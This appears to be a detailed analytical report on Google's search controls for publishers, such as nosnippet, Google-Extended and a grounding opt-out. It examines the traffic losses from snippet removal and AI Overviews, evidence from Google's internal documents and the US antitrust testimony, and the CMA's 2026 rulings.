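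The moderate version differed from nosnippet, though how much depends on whether "publication title" meant the article's headline or only the newspaper's name. 9to5Google's *Google reveals 45% traffic decline to news sites w/ snippet-less Search results* took the second reading, describing results without snippets, headlines or images. If that is right, searchers saw much less than they would with nosnippet, which keeps the full title and may keep a thumbnail image. The experiment was milder in one respect, because nosnippet also removes video previews. The CMA described the experiment's display as "broadly in line" with nosnippet, which is fair only if Google kept the headlines.

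Google also appears to have cut the previews of news publishers as a group. Many users turned to non-news sites, social media and video sites, and Google searches rose as people looked for other ways to find information. A single news site that adopts nosnippet would compete with rivals that keep their snippets. Someone looking for a report on an election could pick another newspaper from the results, so the site might lose more than 45%. It might also lose less, because it would keep its headline. Google published nothing that shows which effect is larger.

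Google also did not publish the experiment's sample size, dates or margin of error, or say how it chose the users. It was more open about a later test. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025) describes how Google removed European news from the results of 1% of users in eight countries. That test measured what news is worth to Google, not what a snippet is worth to a publisher.

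In 2019 Google was arguing that snippets help publishers, so it had a reason to want experiments to show a large loss from removing them. By 2026 such a result undermined its defence of nosnippet.

The CMA acknowledged that the experiment predates AI answers in Search. In 2019 the snippet was often the only text a searcher read before choosing a link. Now the searcher may already have read an AI Overview. The snippet could matter less to someone who knows the gist, or more to someone looking for a detail the overview left out. The 45% figure is therefore a rough guide to how much a site loses by using nosnippet today.

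### Axel Springer's two weeks without snippets

A case from Germany comes closer to nosnippet. In June 2014, VG Media, a group that represented Axel Springer, Burda and other publishers, sued Google to make it pay for using their articles. *Google removes news snippets in Germany legal fight* (2014) reported that Google would show only links and headlines for several of their sites from 9 October, but according to Nieman Lab, Google stopped showing the snippets on 23 October. Some publishers quickly gave Google a free licence to restore them. Axel Springer refused until 5 November for four titles, which International Business Times listed as Die Welt, Computer Bild, Sport Bild and Auto Bild.

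Axel Springer reported that traffic to its sites had fallen by about 40% from Google and about 80% from Google News. Searchers could still read the headlines, as they can with nosnippet, but Google had removed the thumbnail images as well as the snippets. The missing images may explain part of the loss, especially in Google News.

The comparison of traffic before and after the change lasted two weeks and had no control group, even though news traffic rises and falls with events. Axel Springer also had a stake in the result. It said it had held out to "document the effects of the downgrading" for its legal proceedings, according to Softpedia's *German Publisher Axel Springer Finally Agrees to Let Google Use Snippets*.

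The 40% and 45% figures are close, but each came from a company that wanted to show how much removing previews hurts publishers. The figures make a substantial loss likely for news sites but don't establish its exact size.

### Tests by the search industry

The search marketing company Moz (2020) ran a better-controlled experiment with the testing firm SearchPilot. In January 2020, Google had stopped repeating a page in the results below if it already appeared in the featured snippet box, and Moz wanted to know whether a site would do better to leave the box. It ran a split test, which compares changed pages with similar, unchanged ones. Moz added the data-nosnippet attribute to the main content of blog posts that held featured snippets.

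SEOPressor's *Bad to Opt-Out from Featured Snippet?* (2020) reports that posts opted out of featured snippets lost them almost at once, and that traffic to those posts fell by 12%. In one example SEOPressor reproduced, Moz's page ranked second after losing the snippet.

The 12% figure does not isolate the value of an ordinary snippet. According to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*, marked text disappears from both featured and ordinary snippets, so Moz's posts lost both the featured snippet and the best text for their ordinary listing. They could still show some snippet, which a page with nosnippet cannot. The test also covered only one marketing blog, whose readers may behave differently from people looking for news.

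SearchPilot used the same attribute in another test to find out whether a site's own descriptions worked better than the text Google chose from the page. It included the test in *8 Losing SEO A/B tests*, a collection of changes that failed. This is a bad sign for the workaround of marking a whole article with the attribute and relying on the site's own description.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of nosnippet itself since AI Overviews launched. Google has relevant data, and the CMA cited some of it alongside the 45% figure as further evidence about what sites lose by using nosnippet, but redacted the results.

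### Does nosnippet also lower a page's ranking?

The public evidence for the CMA's claim that nosnippet is likely to affect ranking is much weaker. The 45% figure concerns traffic, not ranking. The CMA's reasoning about how searchers use snippets explains why a listing without one would get fewer clicks, but not why Google would move it down the page. The redacted Google data may bear on ranking, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

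Public statements by Google's staff suggest instead that nosnippet does not lower a page's ranking, though they do not quite settle the matter. Danny Sullivan of Google explained that site owners cannot use nosnippet to stop parts of a page from "being indexed for ranking", as Search Engine Roundtable reported, so the hidden text still helps Google judge what the page is about. In 2022 his colleague John Mueller was asked whether a page without a robots meta tag ranks worse, and said that ranking does not require one. This does not establish that a page with nosnippet ranks equally well. The broader claim that these tags are not ranking signals at all is the journalist's summary in Search Engine Journal's *Google Answers If Meta Robots Tags Affect Search Rankings*, which also notes that the tags can change how often people click.

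There is no public evidence that Google directly penalizes pages for using nosnippet, but an indirect effect is possible if Google takes account of clicks when it ranks pages. A listing without a snippet would attract fewer clicks, and Google might rank it lower over time. Google described something similar to the CMA when they discussed a future opt-out from AI Overviews, suggesting that a publisher who opted out would have fewer opportunities to attract clicks. The CMA treated this as an example of a second-order effect that could lower a site's ranking. A short experiment could easily miss such a change, so the loss from nosnippet may grow after the first month.

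### What an AI Overview costs the sites below it

Publishers also lose clicks by staying in AI Overviews. Google measured this loss in a randomised experiment on queries that would trigger an overview, comparing clicks when it showed the overview with clicks when it did not. The CMA reported that publishers received fewer clicks when the overview appeared, but redacted the percentage and a sentence about something the experiment did not take into account. The loss would be smaller across all searches than on these queries, because overviews appeared on only a minority of UK searches in June 2025.

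The first public estimates compared ordinary browsing and search data. Gülen (2025), in *Research*, summarised studies by two search marketing companies, Ahrefs and Amsive, which found that clicks fell steeply when overviews appeared, especially for informational queries that did not mention a brand. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US users in March 2025 and found that they were much less likely to click a result on a page with an overview, according to *Surprising no one, new research says AI Overviews cause massive drop*.

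Comparisons like these can mislead because Google tends to show overviews for questions that a short answer can settle, and people might click less after such searches even without an overview. Another approach is to compare traffic to English Wikipedia articles, as overviews spread in the US, with traffic to the same articles in other languages. This partly addresses the problem, but other events in the same months could have affected traffic differently across languages.

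Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided these difficulties with a field experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for up to two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one randomly chosen group. For another, it removed each overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap.

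Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, while people for whom the extension hid it clicked 0.61. The overview reduced clicks to the sites on the page by about 38%. On searches that did not trigger an overview, the two groups' click rates were statistically indistinguishable, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. PPC Land reported that, after a revision in June, the estimated loss was 39.8%, and searches that ended without a click were 34.5% more common when the overview appeared.

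Sites lost visits mainly on searches where the overview was at the top of the page, and the three highest-ranked results gained the most when the overview disappeared. A site that usually ranks first may therefore lose more than the average. Neither ad clicks nor the number of searches changed, so extra searching did not make up for the lost visits.

Google's head of Search, Liz Reid, has argued that overviews mainly remove "bounce clicks", visits that end almost as soon as they begin. If so, the extra visits in the group without overviews should have been shorter, but Search Engine Journal reported that in both groups about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds and about four in ten same-tab clicks led back to the results page. Google has not released data to support Reid's claim.

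The experiment provides the best public estimate of the loss, though it leaves out phones and people outside the US. The researchers also sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. Its members clicked through to publishers much less often than people using ordinary Search, but the researchers call this result exploratory because so many members dropped out or got around the extension.

### One site's exit leaves the overview in place

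Agarwal and Sen measured the effect of removing the whole overview, which no single publisher can do. If the gardening site marks its article with nosnippet, Google can still answer a question about lawn weeds from dozens of other gardening sites. The overview that was taking the site's clicks stays in the same place, and searchers have as much reason as before to stop reading there.

When the CMA considered whether opt-outs would harm searchers, it expected Google's large index to contain substitutes for much of the withdrawn content, an argument it repeated in its June decision. Those substitutes would limit the harm to searchers, but they could also make a publisher less likely to recover lost clicks by opting out. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers may feel unable to opt out because overviews are so prominent and so many people rely on them.

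A site that leaves AI Overviews also loses a small number of clicks, because the overviews no longer link to its pages. In an article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen estimate that links inside overviews get about 8% of all clicks. They conclude that a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic from a results page with an overview, whether it opts in or out. This holds for any opt-out that works one site at a time, even one that keeps the snippet.

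One exception is a newspaper's exclusive story. If no other site has repeated the facts, Google may have nothing else from which to write an overview. Many publishers leaving together could also make overviews worse or less frequent on some subjects. But a publisher deciding alone cannot count on others to leave too, and each one that stays supplies material that Google can use in place of the withdrawn text.

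### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a site would get 100,000 clicks a month from Google Search if there were no overviews. Let *s* be the share of those clicks that come from queries where an overview now appears, and *d* the share of clicks on those queries that the overview removes. If the site does not opt out, it keeps 100,000 × (1 − *sd*) clicks.

With *s* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.5, 60,000 clicks come from queries without overviews and are unaffected. The other 40,000 fall to 20,000, so the site keeps 80,000.

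Suppose the site now puts nosnippet on every page and loses 45% of its clicks, as in Google's 2019 experiment. If leaving the overviews recovers none of the clicks lost to them, the site keeps 55% of 80,000, or 44,000. If it somehow recovers all of them, the site keeps 55% of 100,000, or 55,000. Both totals are far below the 80,000 clicks it gets without nosnippet.

Even with full recovery, nosnippet gives the higher total only if 55,000 is more than 100,000 × (1 − *sd*), so *sd* must exceed 0.45. In the example it is 0.2. The table gives the totals for some other values.

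| *s* | *d* | Clicks if the site stays in | Clicks with nosnippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 84,000 | 46,200 to 55,000 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 80,000 | 44,000 to 55,000 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 60,000 | 33,000 to 55,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 46,000 | 25,300 to 55,000 |

A *d* of 0.4 is close to the loss Agarwal and Sen measured. At that rate, nosnippet reduces total clicks even for a site that gets all its clicks from queries with an overview, as the third row shows. It can increase clicks in the last row, where both values are high. Since owners can apply the tag page by page, that row might describe a single article that answers a simple question. But nosnippet would still have to recover about 70% of the clicks lost to overviews before the article gained clicks overall, and the overview would probably still appear.

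The calculation assumes that the 45% loss is the same for queries with and without overviews, that every click is equally valuable, and that the site's ranking does not change. It also ignores clicks from links inside the overview, which the site would lose by leaving, so the true minimum could be somewhat lower than the table shows. The 42% from the field experiment cannot be used as the value of *s*, because *s* is a share of one site's clicks and not of all searches. It may be low for a site that people mostly find by typing its name and high for a site full of short factual answers.

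The 45% is the weakest number here, but the result depends on it only partly. If nosnippet reduced clicks by only 15%, the site in the main example would keep between 68,000 and 85,000 clicks, so it could gain by leaving AI Overviews if it recovered most of the clicks lost to them. If it recovered none, it would do worse than by staying in, and this holds for any snippet loss above zero.

These losses affect only one of a news publisher's sources of readers. In data the CMA collected from 13 news and press publishers, clicks from Google Search, excluding the Discover feed, made up about 28% of traffic. Google has disputed the CMA's method for estimating its share. Based on the CMA's figure, a typical publisher in the group that lost 45% of those clicks would lose about 13% of its total traffic, plus any loss from Discover, where nosnippet also applies.

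## What Google's internal documents and testimony show

A month before AI Overviews launched in the US, Google staff discussed letting sites opt out of AI answers while staying in ordinary search. The evidence comes from the US government's monopoly case against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and he heard evidence on remedies in April and May 2025. The Justice Department wanted him to order, among other things, a separate opt-out for each of Google's AI models and products. Its lawyers questioned Google executives about an internal slide deck on publisher controls and about Google's use of content whose owners had opted out of AI training.

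### Six options for publishers

The deck, Google's *Search (incl SGE) Publisher Controls*, was last updated on 12 April 2024. SGE stands for Search Generative Experience, the test version of AI Overviews. Press Gazette attributes the slides to Chetna Bindra, a director of product management at Google, whose username is the first of three product contacts on the cover. The Justice Department posted three pages, numbered across a span of 27, and the government's court filings cite at least two other pages.

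One slide lists six answers to the question of how much control publishers should have in Search. The table's labels follow the transcription in Search Engine World's *Googles 5 Options and How it Decided to Force Websites into AI*.

| Option | What a publisher could do | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No new controls | use the existing controls, or leave the index | likely unstable |
| 2. No new controls, but a new message about nosnippet | use nosnippet to limit grounding as well as display | likely unstable |
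| 3. Section-level noindex | keep parts of a page out of indexing, training and display | for discussion |
| 4. Opt-out from answer features | stay out of "answer-forward features" but keep snippets and ranking | for discussion |
| 5. Opt-out from SGE display | keep content from being displayed in SGE, but not out of training | for discussion |
| 6. Opt-out from SGE grounding | stop Google from retrieving its content for AI answers | hard red line |

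Press Gazette lists the new message about nosnippet among the ideas "for discussion", so accounts differ on how the message was labelled. The posted pages do not define "likely unstable", but it probably means Google's staff did not expect the position to last.

With no new controls, the gardening site would still have had to choose between hiding its snippet, leaving the index and accepting the overviews. The new message would only have given it more information. The slide describes the tag as "positioned as display only", which matches Google's public rule at the time. Since this option involved no new control, presumably the tag already limited grounding and Google had not told site owners.

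Section-level noindex would have let the site remove its five-step method from Google's index and keep the introduction in it. Google would then have had no indexed copy of the method to give to a model, but an overview could still have used the introduction. The article would also probably have stopped ranking for searches that only the method matched, which doesn't happen with data-nosnippet.

The opt-out from answer features looks much closer to what publishers wanted. The slide gives "Web Answers", apparently Google's internal name for featured snippets, as an example of such a feature. The gardening site would have kept its ordinary snippet and its ranking. However, the slide describes the opt-out as a control over display, so a model might still have been able to read the article and paraphrase it. In a reply to Google's proposed findings, the Department of Justice (2025) cited another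 page of the deck, which described an option for publishers to restrict their content to "traditional web + image results" and keep it out of features such as AI Overviews.

An opt-out from SGE display alone might have left the site worse off. The site would have lost its link in the overview, but Google would still have trained on the article. The slide treats grounding as a separate matter, so Google might also have used the article to write its answer.

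Only the last option would expressly have kept a publisher's text away from the model when someone asked a question. Training would have continued, but the slide lists no loss of snippet or ranking. As described, this option meets all three conditions of a real opt-out, and it resembles the setting that Google released in 2026.

### Where Google drew the "hard red line"

Press accounts disagree about what the "hard red line" ruled out. According to NDTV's *Google Decided Against Offering Publishers Options In AI Search*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, Google would require every publisher that wanted to appear in search results to supply content for its AI features too. 9to5Google's *Google’s AI Mode is ‘the definition of theft,’ publishers say* applies the phrase to any explicit separation of Google's AI tools from the rest of Search. Press Gazette and Search Engine World apply it only to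 the grounding opt-out.

The slide fits the narrower reading better. In April 2024, Google's staff had ruled out the opt-out that would have kept a publisher's text from the model, but options that only hid the text or link from searchers remained open. Staff marked an opt-out from SGE display "for discussion", even though it would also have separated the AI feature from ordinary results.

The broader reading is still a fair description of what publishers got, since Google launched AI Overviews with no AI-only opt-out of any kind.

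### The recommendation and the reasons for it

The team proposed the new message about nosnippet on a slide headed "Aligned product recommendation". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025) found it odd that Google seemed to have picked an option marked "likely unstable". The recommendation calls the option a "holding position" and the minimum Google should do, so the team seems to have wanted something that would serve for the launch, whether or not it lasted.

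The team that recommended nosnippet advised Google to "silently update" its documentation, with no public announcement, before its developer conference in May. The team knew that the tag also removed publishers' snippets from ordinary listings, and it advised Google to mention this in the documentation and make clear that nosnippet affected more than display.

They were less willing to discuss training and grounding. The advice on training was to avoid saying that nosnippet opted a publisher out, because the team did not want to "get into the details" of how training for Gemini differed from training for SGE and for other Google models. This explains why the team kept quiet about the distinction, but does not show that a separate control would be hard to build.

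NDTV reported that Google went further and concluded that giving publishers a choice would make training AI models in Search too complicated. This conclusion does not appear on the three posted pages. Bloomberg's reporters may have taken it from another page or read the advice about wording too broadly.

The team recommended not saying that nosnippet opted publishers out of grounding, "as this is evolving into a space for monetization". A note added after a meeting reads "there might be flexibility here". The slide does not specify who would make the money. Brooke Hartley Moy, chief executive of Infactory, an AI startup that works with publishers, connected the decision to licensing. Hartley Moy told Bloomberg that publishers hope to charge AI companies for grounding, and that they have less bargaining power if Google can use their pages without a deal. "Monetization" could also refer to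 Google's own income, from advertising around AI answers or from selling grounding to software developers.

All of these readings are commercial, but the phrase explains a choice of words. Press Gazette presented it as Google's reason for refusing the grounding opt-out, connecting a remark on one slide to a label on another. The connection is plausible, because a company that expects to earn money from grounding has a reason not to let publishers refuse it. However, that connection does not appear in the posted pages, and neither does any reason for the red line.

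Google followed the main recommendation and launched AI Overviews in May 2024 without a new control. It did not follow all the advice on wording. In its later public rule on "direct input", Google came close to telling publishers that nosnippet stops grounding. The "flexibility" in the note may have led to that change.

A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg the deck was "an early-stage list of options in an evolving space" that "doesn't reflect feasibility or actual decisions". That description fits the slide listing six options, none of which has an engineering estimate. It fits the recommendation slide much less well, because the team had labelled that slide "aligned" and was ready to draft public wording a month before the launch.

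Testimony by Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, also ties the deck to the decision. According to the Department of Justice's post-hearing proposed findings of fact (2025), Reid was asked about the deck in court, and Google chose in April 2024 to keep the existing controls and to update its documentation but not "shout it to the world". This is one party's summary of a transcript, but it matches what Google did.

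### Training on content after an opt-out

Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, also clarified in testimony at the hearing on 2 May 2025 whether Google-Extended kept publishers' articles out of the models behind AI Overviews.

Collins said the opt-out from AI training applied only to work by Google DeepMind, according to Bloomberg's *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*. Diana Aguilar, a Justice Department lawyer, asked whether Google's search organisation could take a Gemini model and train it on data that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied.

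Collins was asked what the Search team was able to do, and the answer meant that it could use opted-out content that DeepMind had excluded. The Justice Department cited other testimony on what the team actually did. By the department's account, Reid testified that Search continued to fine-tune its models on opted-out content, and a second Google witness, Parakh, said in a deposition that Google-Extended did not cover the training of generative models within Search.

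Aguilar then asked how much more data the Search team had than DeepMind. Collins did not know, so Aguilar produced an internal document dated 26 August 2024, "Search GenAI <> Gemini v3". According to the document, Google had started with 160 billion tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and filtered out 80 billion because publishers had withheld the material from AI training. Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed 50% of the data, and Collins confirmed that they had.

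This figure counts text, not publishers, so it does not show that half of publishers had opted out, as Singh and Scott Morton (2025) concluded in *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*. Ten archives of 8 billion tokens each would account for the whole 80 billion, even if thousands of smaller sites had not opted out. Their own paper cites a Reuters Institute study in which only 36% of leading US news organisations had blocked Google-Extended. It also describes the 160 billion tokens as Google's training corpus, but leading models of the time trained on trillions of tokens, so the number more likely refers to one dataset.

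Even so, the figure shows that a training opt-out could deprive Google of a great deal of text, which gave the company a reason to keep the opt-out narrow. It also shows that Google could identify opted-out material and filter it from a very large dataset. It does not measure what AI Overviews would have lost if publishers had been able to refuse the use of their content for grounding.

The same testimony indicates that DeepMind removed the opted-out material, and Google had never offered Google-Extended as a control for Search, so Singh and Scott Morton go too far in arguing that Google did not honour the opt-out. Their argument that Google disclosed too little is stronger. The trade press had reported that Google-Extended did not cover the test overviews, but it was much harder to learn that Search might train its own models on the blocked text.

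### Did a separate opt-out need a separate model?

Reid gave the fullest technical defence of Google's position on 6 May 2025, under questioning by a Google lawyer. The results page can have several generative AI features, and Google does not build a separate model for each. If a publisher could join one feature and refuse another, Reid testified, "every single feature on the page needs a different model." Google would then need more chips and would have to keep all those models efficient and fast, which Reid said "adds enormous complexity."

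Reid's argument is a reasonable answer to the Justice Department's proposal, which would have let publishers opt out of training model by model and product by product. Once a model has been trained on an article, it is hard to remove the article's influence from one feature and keep it in another. But Google could let publishers opt out of grounding without building a separate model, as its handling of nosnippet and Google-Extended had already shown. Reid's testimony therefore does little to support the claim that Google had a technical reason to refuse a grounding opt-out.

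Reid also accepted a simpler kind of training opt-out. In a passage that the Justice Department quoted, Reid described a publisher asking Google to leave its page out of a model that Google was only starting to build, and said "That's fine." Reid objected to removing content from finished models and to creating more models.

### What the records prove about intent

Singh and Scott Morton interpret these records most harshly. In their view, Google knew of several options that would have given publishers more control and picked "the most exploitative" one. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online creators, made a similar criticism to Bloomberg, calling the deck "a little bit damning".

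Singh and Scott Morton are right about what Google knew. Before AI Overviews launched, Google's staff had described controls that would have separated AI answers from ordinary snippets, and they understood that nosnippet did not. But Singh and Scott Morton relied on press reports for their list of options. That list includes asking publishers for permission first and letting them refuse training while staying fully indexed, and neither option is among the six on the slide.

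Google's knowledge of a grounding opt-out does not explain why it refused to offer one. Google may have wanted to keep a source of income, or feared that overviews would become less accurate if many good sites left. 9to5Google took the second view, arguing that the new tools would be useless if enough sites opted out and that Google had acted "in the interest of building a better product". Google may also have thought that a new control would take too long to build before May. The refusal is consistent with each of these motives, and people in the same meeting could have had different ones.

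The remark about monetisation is the best public evidence of a commercial motive. It shows that people working on the controls were thinking about money when they discussed grounding, which makes a purely technical explanation hard to believe, but it does not show that money was the deciding factor. A page that has not been posted publicly could be more revealing. The Justice Department cited it as "discussing how to limit publisher opt-out options to best benefit Google", but the department was Google's opponent in the case, and "benefit" could mean revenue, product quality or reduced legal risk.

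The court had little reason to investigate Google's reasons further. The opt-out was a small part of a case about Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google's *Defendant's Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2025) notes that the government presented no witness on the provision. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, declined to order an opt-out because it bore no relationship to Google's unlawful conduct, so the ruling did not depend on why Google had withheld one. In a passage quoted by Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, Mehta did accept that publishers could not opt out of fine-tuning for Search or of display in AI Overviews, but this finding does not explain why Google had that policy.

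The April 2024 deck also can't explain all of Google's later decisions. It recommended an interim policy, which Google kept for two years, through the launch of AI Mode and growing complaints from publishers. Google's reasons for keeping the policy in 2025 may have differed from its reasons for adopting it. Minutes of the meeting mentioned on the slide would be better evidence of motive, as would Google's own estimates of how much a grounding opt-out would reduce its revenue or the quality of its answers. The Justice Department cited neither in its proposed findings on publisher controls.

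## Google's stated reasons and how regulators and courts judged them

Google made its public case mainly to the CMA. The reasons it gave there were about engineering, the quality of Search and fairness between itself and publishers, unlike the April 2024 slides, which mention monetisation. It set out these arguments in a 58-page response on 25 February 2026, four weeks after the CMA published its own findings.

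By then Google no longer opposed the CMA's central proposal. It called an opt-out from grounding in its Search AI features "achievable" and objected mainly to additions that publishers wanted. Its response is therefore only indirect evidence of why it had offered no such control before, but it shows which obstacles Google was willing to defend in public.

### The CMA's finding that publishers had too little choice

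The CMA's reasoning started with Google's position in search. Publishers cannot realistically block Googlebot, because blocking it means leaving the search engine most people in the UK use. Google then decides what else to do with the pages it has collected. A publisher that allows Googlebot has agreed to appear in Search, but it might not agree to supply AI answers if Google asked separately.

The CMA concluded that the existing controls did not give publishers that separate choice, because using nosnippet did them too much harm and they could not tell what Google-Extended covered. The CMA wanted to prevent Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its generative AI alongside its traditional search engine. Competition lawyers call this kind of conduct tying, in which a firm with power over one product makes its customers accept another.

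The CMA expected the lack of choice to harm publishers. They could not withdraw from AI answers that reduced clicks to their sites, and they had little leverage to negotiate payment. Google also had less reason to credit its sources clearly and accurately, because publishers could not withdraw if it didn't. One publisher had estimated internally that losing all its unpaid search traffic would cost it about £5 million a year in advertising and subscriptions.

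Google disputed how much publishers depend on it. In the CMA's data from 13 news and press publishers, Google Search and Discover supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Google called the method seriously flawed and objected that a few news publishers could not represent the whole web. In June the CMA declined to gather more evidence because it thought the benefits missing from its estimate were larger than any overstatement. That reasoning may be enough for a cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't show how much sites outside the news industry depend on Google.

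The behaviour of site owners is better evidence on that question. In *Google's AI advantage*, Palmieri and Hufnagel used data from Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites' traffic and sells a tool for blocking AI crawlers. Between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many of the tool's users blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot. In *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, Cooper and Arnao (2026) cite studies in which very few sites, in some samples less than 1%, blocked Googlebot. Many owners who block other AI companies' crawlers evidently allow Google's, most likely because they need its search traffic.

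Google also denied that its AI features caused publishers' losses. It pointed out that news sites had been losing visitors to social media for a decade, whereas AI Overviews reached the UK only in September 2024 and AI Mode in July 2025. It added that total clicks from Search to publishers had not materially changed and now went to a more diverse set of sites. But AI Overviews could still have added to the long decline, and Google found in its own randomised experiment that they did. Individual sites can also lose many clicks while the total stays steady.

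### Is Search one product?

Google opposed giving publishers separate traffic figures for each feature, on the grounds that Search is one integrated product. It thought such figures would mislead because it constantly adds and removes features, which compete for space on the results page. It later told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasingly becoming a single experience.

The argument is somewhat persuasive against separate opt-outs for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Several publishers wanted separate opt-outs because the two features send different amounts of traffic. These publishers also feared that sites needing to appear in AI Overviews would otherwise have to accept AI Mode too. The CMA thought separate opt-outs could work but did not require them, because too many settings might make it harder for publishers to choose.

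Integration is a much weaker argument against a single opt-out from both features. Google already kept nosnippet pages out of AI answers while listing them in ordinary results, so integration did not prevent it from treating the two differently. In the same response, Google also accepted a new control that would separate AI features from the rest of Search.

Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, raised the harder problem that Search uses generative AI in more places than AI Overviews and AI Mode, and that engineers do not agree on where training ends and grounding begins. For example, if Google fetches a page for one answer and stores it, it is unclear whether reusing the page for a later question counts as grounding.

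Cooper and Arnao therefore recommended controls over results publishers can see, such as whether Google quotes a page word for word or links to it. They also warned that Google could avoid a rule limited to grounding by classifying some uses as training. The CMA reduced this risk in June by adding training to the rule. Definitions like these are hard to write for every future feature, but Google could have offered an opt-out for the two features it had already launched and named.

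### Would opt-outs break up the results?

Google's most consistent public concern was the effect on searchers. Ron Eden, a Google product manager, said that new controls must "avoid breaking Search", according to LexisNexis. In its February response, Google warned that page-level opt-outs could produce an inconsistent experience. It did not explain how, but a news site might opt its latest report on a story out and leave an earlier one available. An AI Overview might then repeat errors that the newer report had corrected.

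The CMA thought Google could pay publishers for pages they withdrew from its AI answers if its index held no substitute. Searchers would still see those pages in the ordinary results, and Google had accepted the same kind of gap in its AI answers whenever a site used nosnippet.

Product quality is still the most plausible of Google's public reasons, since a summary drawn from fewer good sources may be worse. But Google did not estimate how much worse its answers would become. Quality is also tied to money here, because publishers whose withdrawal would make the answers worse could charge Google to use their content.

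In arguing against a rule on crediting sources, Google wrote that it was already motivated to credit publishers properly and would be "even more motivated" once they could opt out. Google thus came close to acknowledging the CMA's January argument that the lack of an opt-out had left publishers with less influence over Google.

### Choosing page by page

Google's argument about accuracy was a better objection to page-level opt-outs than its claim about extra crawling, for which the CMA found no evidence. The CMA had suggested that publishers might want to withdraw pages that AI answers misrepresented. Google replied that its models can answer the same question differently each time, so removing one page might not correct an error that occurs across many answers. It preferred to find such errors through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on AI Overviews.

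The CMA also had reasons besides accuracy. A publisher might want to withdraw a page because a summary replaces most visits to it, or because the page contains material that subscribers pay for. With only a site-wide switch, the gardening site would have to withdraw its whole archive to protect one popular guide to lawn weeds. The CMA also expected more publishers to use a control that let them make exceptions.

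Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, which represents UK news publishers, thought Google could build a page-level control modelled on its existing tags. Google later confirmed to the CMA that it could, but wanted nine months to build it. It still opposed any requirement that the control be fast-acting, automatable or compatible with other companies' systems, and warned that the industry might agree on a different standard. The CMA required the control to be "effective and efficient" and promised to reconsider the rule if a new standard emerged.

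### Could refusing fine-tuning harm a site's ranking?

One reason Google gave the CMA for refusing an opt-out from fine-tuning was that the models it fine-tunes for Search also help it understand queries and rank pages. Google argued that if a publisher withheld its articles, these models might judge the articles' relevance less accurately and the site could fall in the results. To avoid this, Google would probably have to maintain two sets of models, one for writing answers and one for ranking. It called the distinction between them a "false dichotomy".

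The News Media Association replied that the two tasks are different because a ranking system puts existing documents in order, while a generative system writes new text. DMG Media, which publishes the *Daily Mail*, rejected the objection on principle in *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services*, arguing that the rule was meant to stop Google from using ranking to obtain content. It also suspected that Google could separate fine-tuning from ranking if it had a commercial reason to. Neither organisation had access to Google's systems, so their technical claims were informed guesses.

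Both also feared that Google would use fine-tuning to get around an opt-out from grounding. DMG Media described a scenario in which Google updated its models so often that it would rarely need to retrieve a new article. It added that fine-tuning could teach a model a newspaper's style and editorial judgement, which the model would retain for later answers. Google had argued that fine-tuning does not create a substitute for a publisher's site, but whether that is true depends on how often Google updates its models and what they retain.

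Google weakened its argument about ranking when it conceded that it could keep blocked content out of the fine-tuning of models used only for AI answers. Withholding an article from those models should not affect a ranking system that doesn't use them. Google's argument still applies to models used for both ranking and AI answers.

The CMA decided that Google could reduce the risk to ranking and that the benefits of control over fine-tuning outweighed the costs. It redacted part of its reasoning about those costs, so outsiders cannot fully check it.

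### Who would be the free-rider?

Google's complaint about free-riding concerned products outside Search. Google called the proposal to split Google-Extended into separate training and grounding controls a "free-rider's charter".

The News Media Association replied that training and grounding have different commercial values. Some publishers' contracts with freelancers and agencies also limit how the publishers may reuse the work. If a single control covered both training and grounding, such a publisher might refuse both to avoid breaking a contract. The association also thought Google might pay for grounding even if it refused to pay for training, where a single deal could set a precedent.

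Part of the dispute is whether traffic from AI products is a fair return for training data. Google's argument depends on this being true, while publishers say they get too little back for the material they provide. The CMA kept Google-Extended as one control without deciding who was right.

In any case, the argument cannot justify refusing to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. A publisher that refuses grounding loses the links in AI answers as well as the summaries, so it cannot be accused of getting AI traffic without paying for it.

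### What Google conceded it could build

Before Google filed its response, the CMA's January paper reported Google's view that a control over grounding in Search AI features was technically feasible. Google also told the CMA that the work would involve "massive complexity". In February, a senior Google executive called it a "huge engineering project" at a London conference, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026). The executive said the challenge was not in blocking content from Search entirely. By March, Google (2026) was "developing" the opt-out it had been "exploring" in January.

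These statements are consistent, because a control can be possible and still take a lot of work. The CMA thought the work would be manageable because Google could build largely on its existing systems and had experience with nosnippet and Google-Extended. In June the CMA also took Google's decision to develop the control as a sign that it would not be very burdensome.

That last inference is weak because Google announced its plans on the day the CMA proposed to force it to act, and a company may accept an expensive project to avoid a stricter rule. The CMA also redacted Google's estimate of when the control could go live and how long it had taken to launch Google-Extended. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Google needed weeks or many months of engineering.

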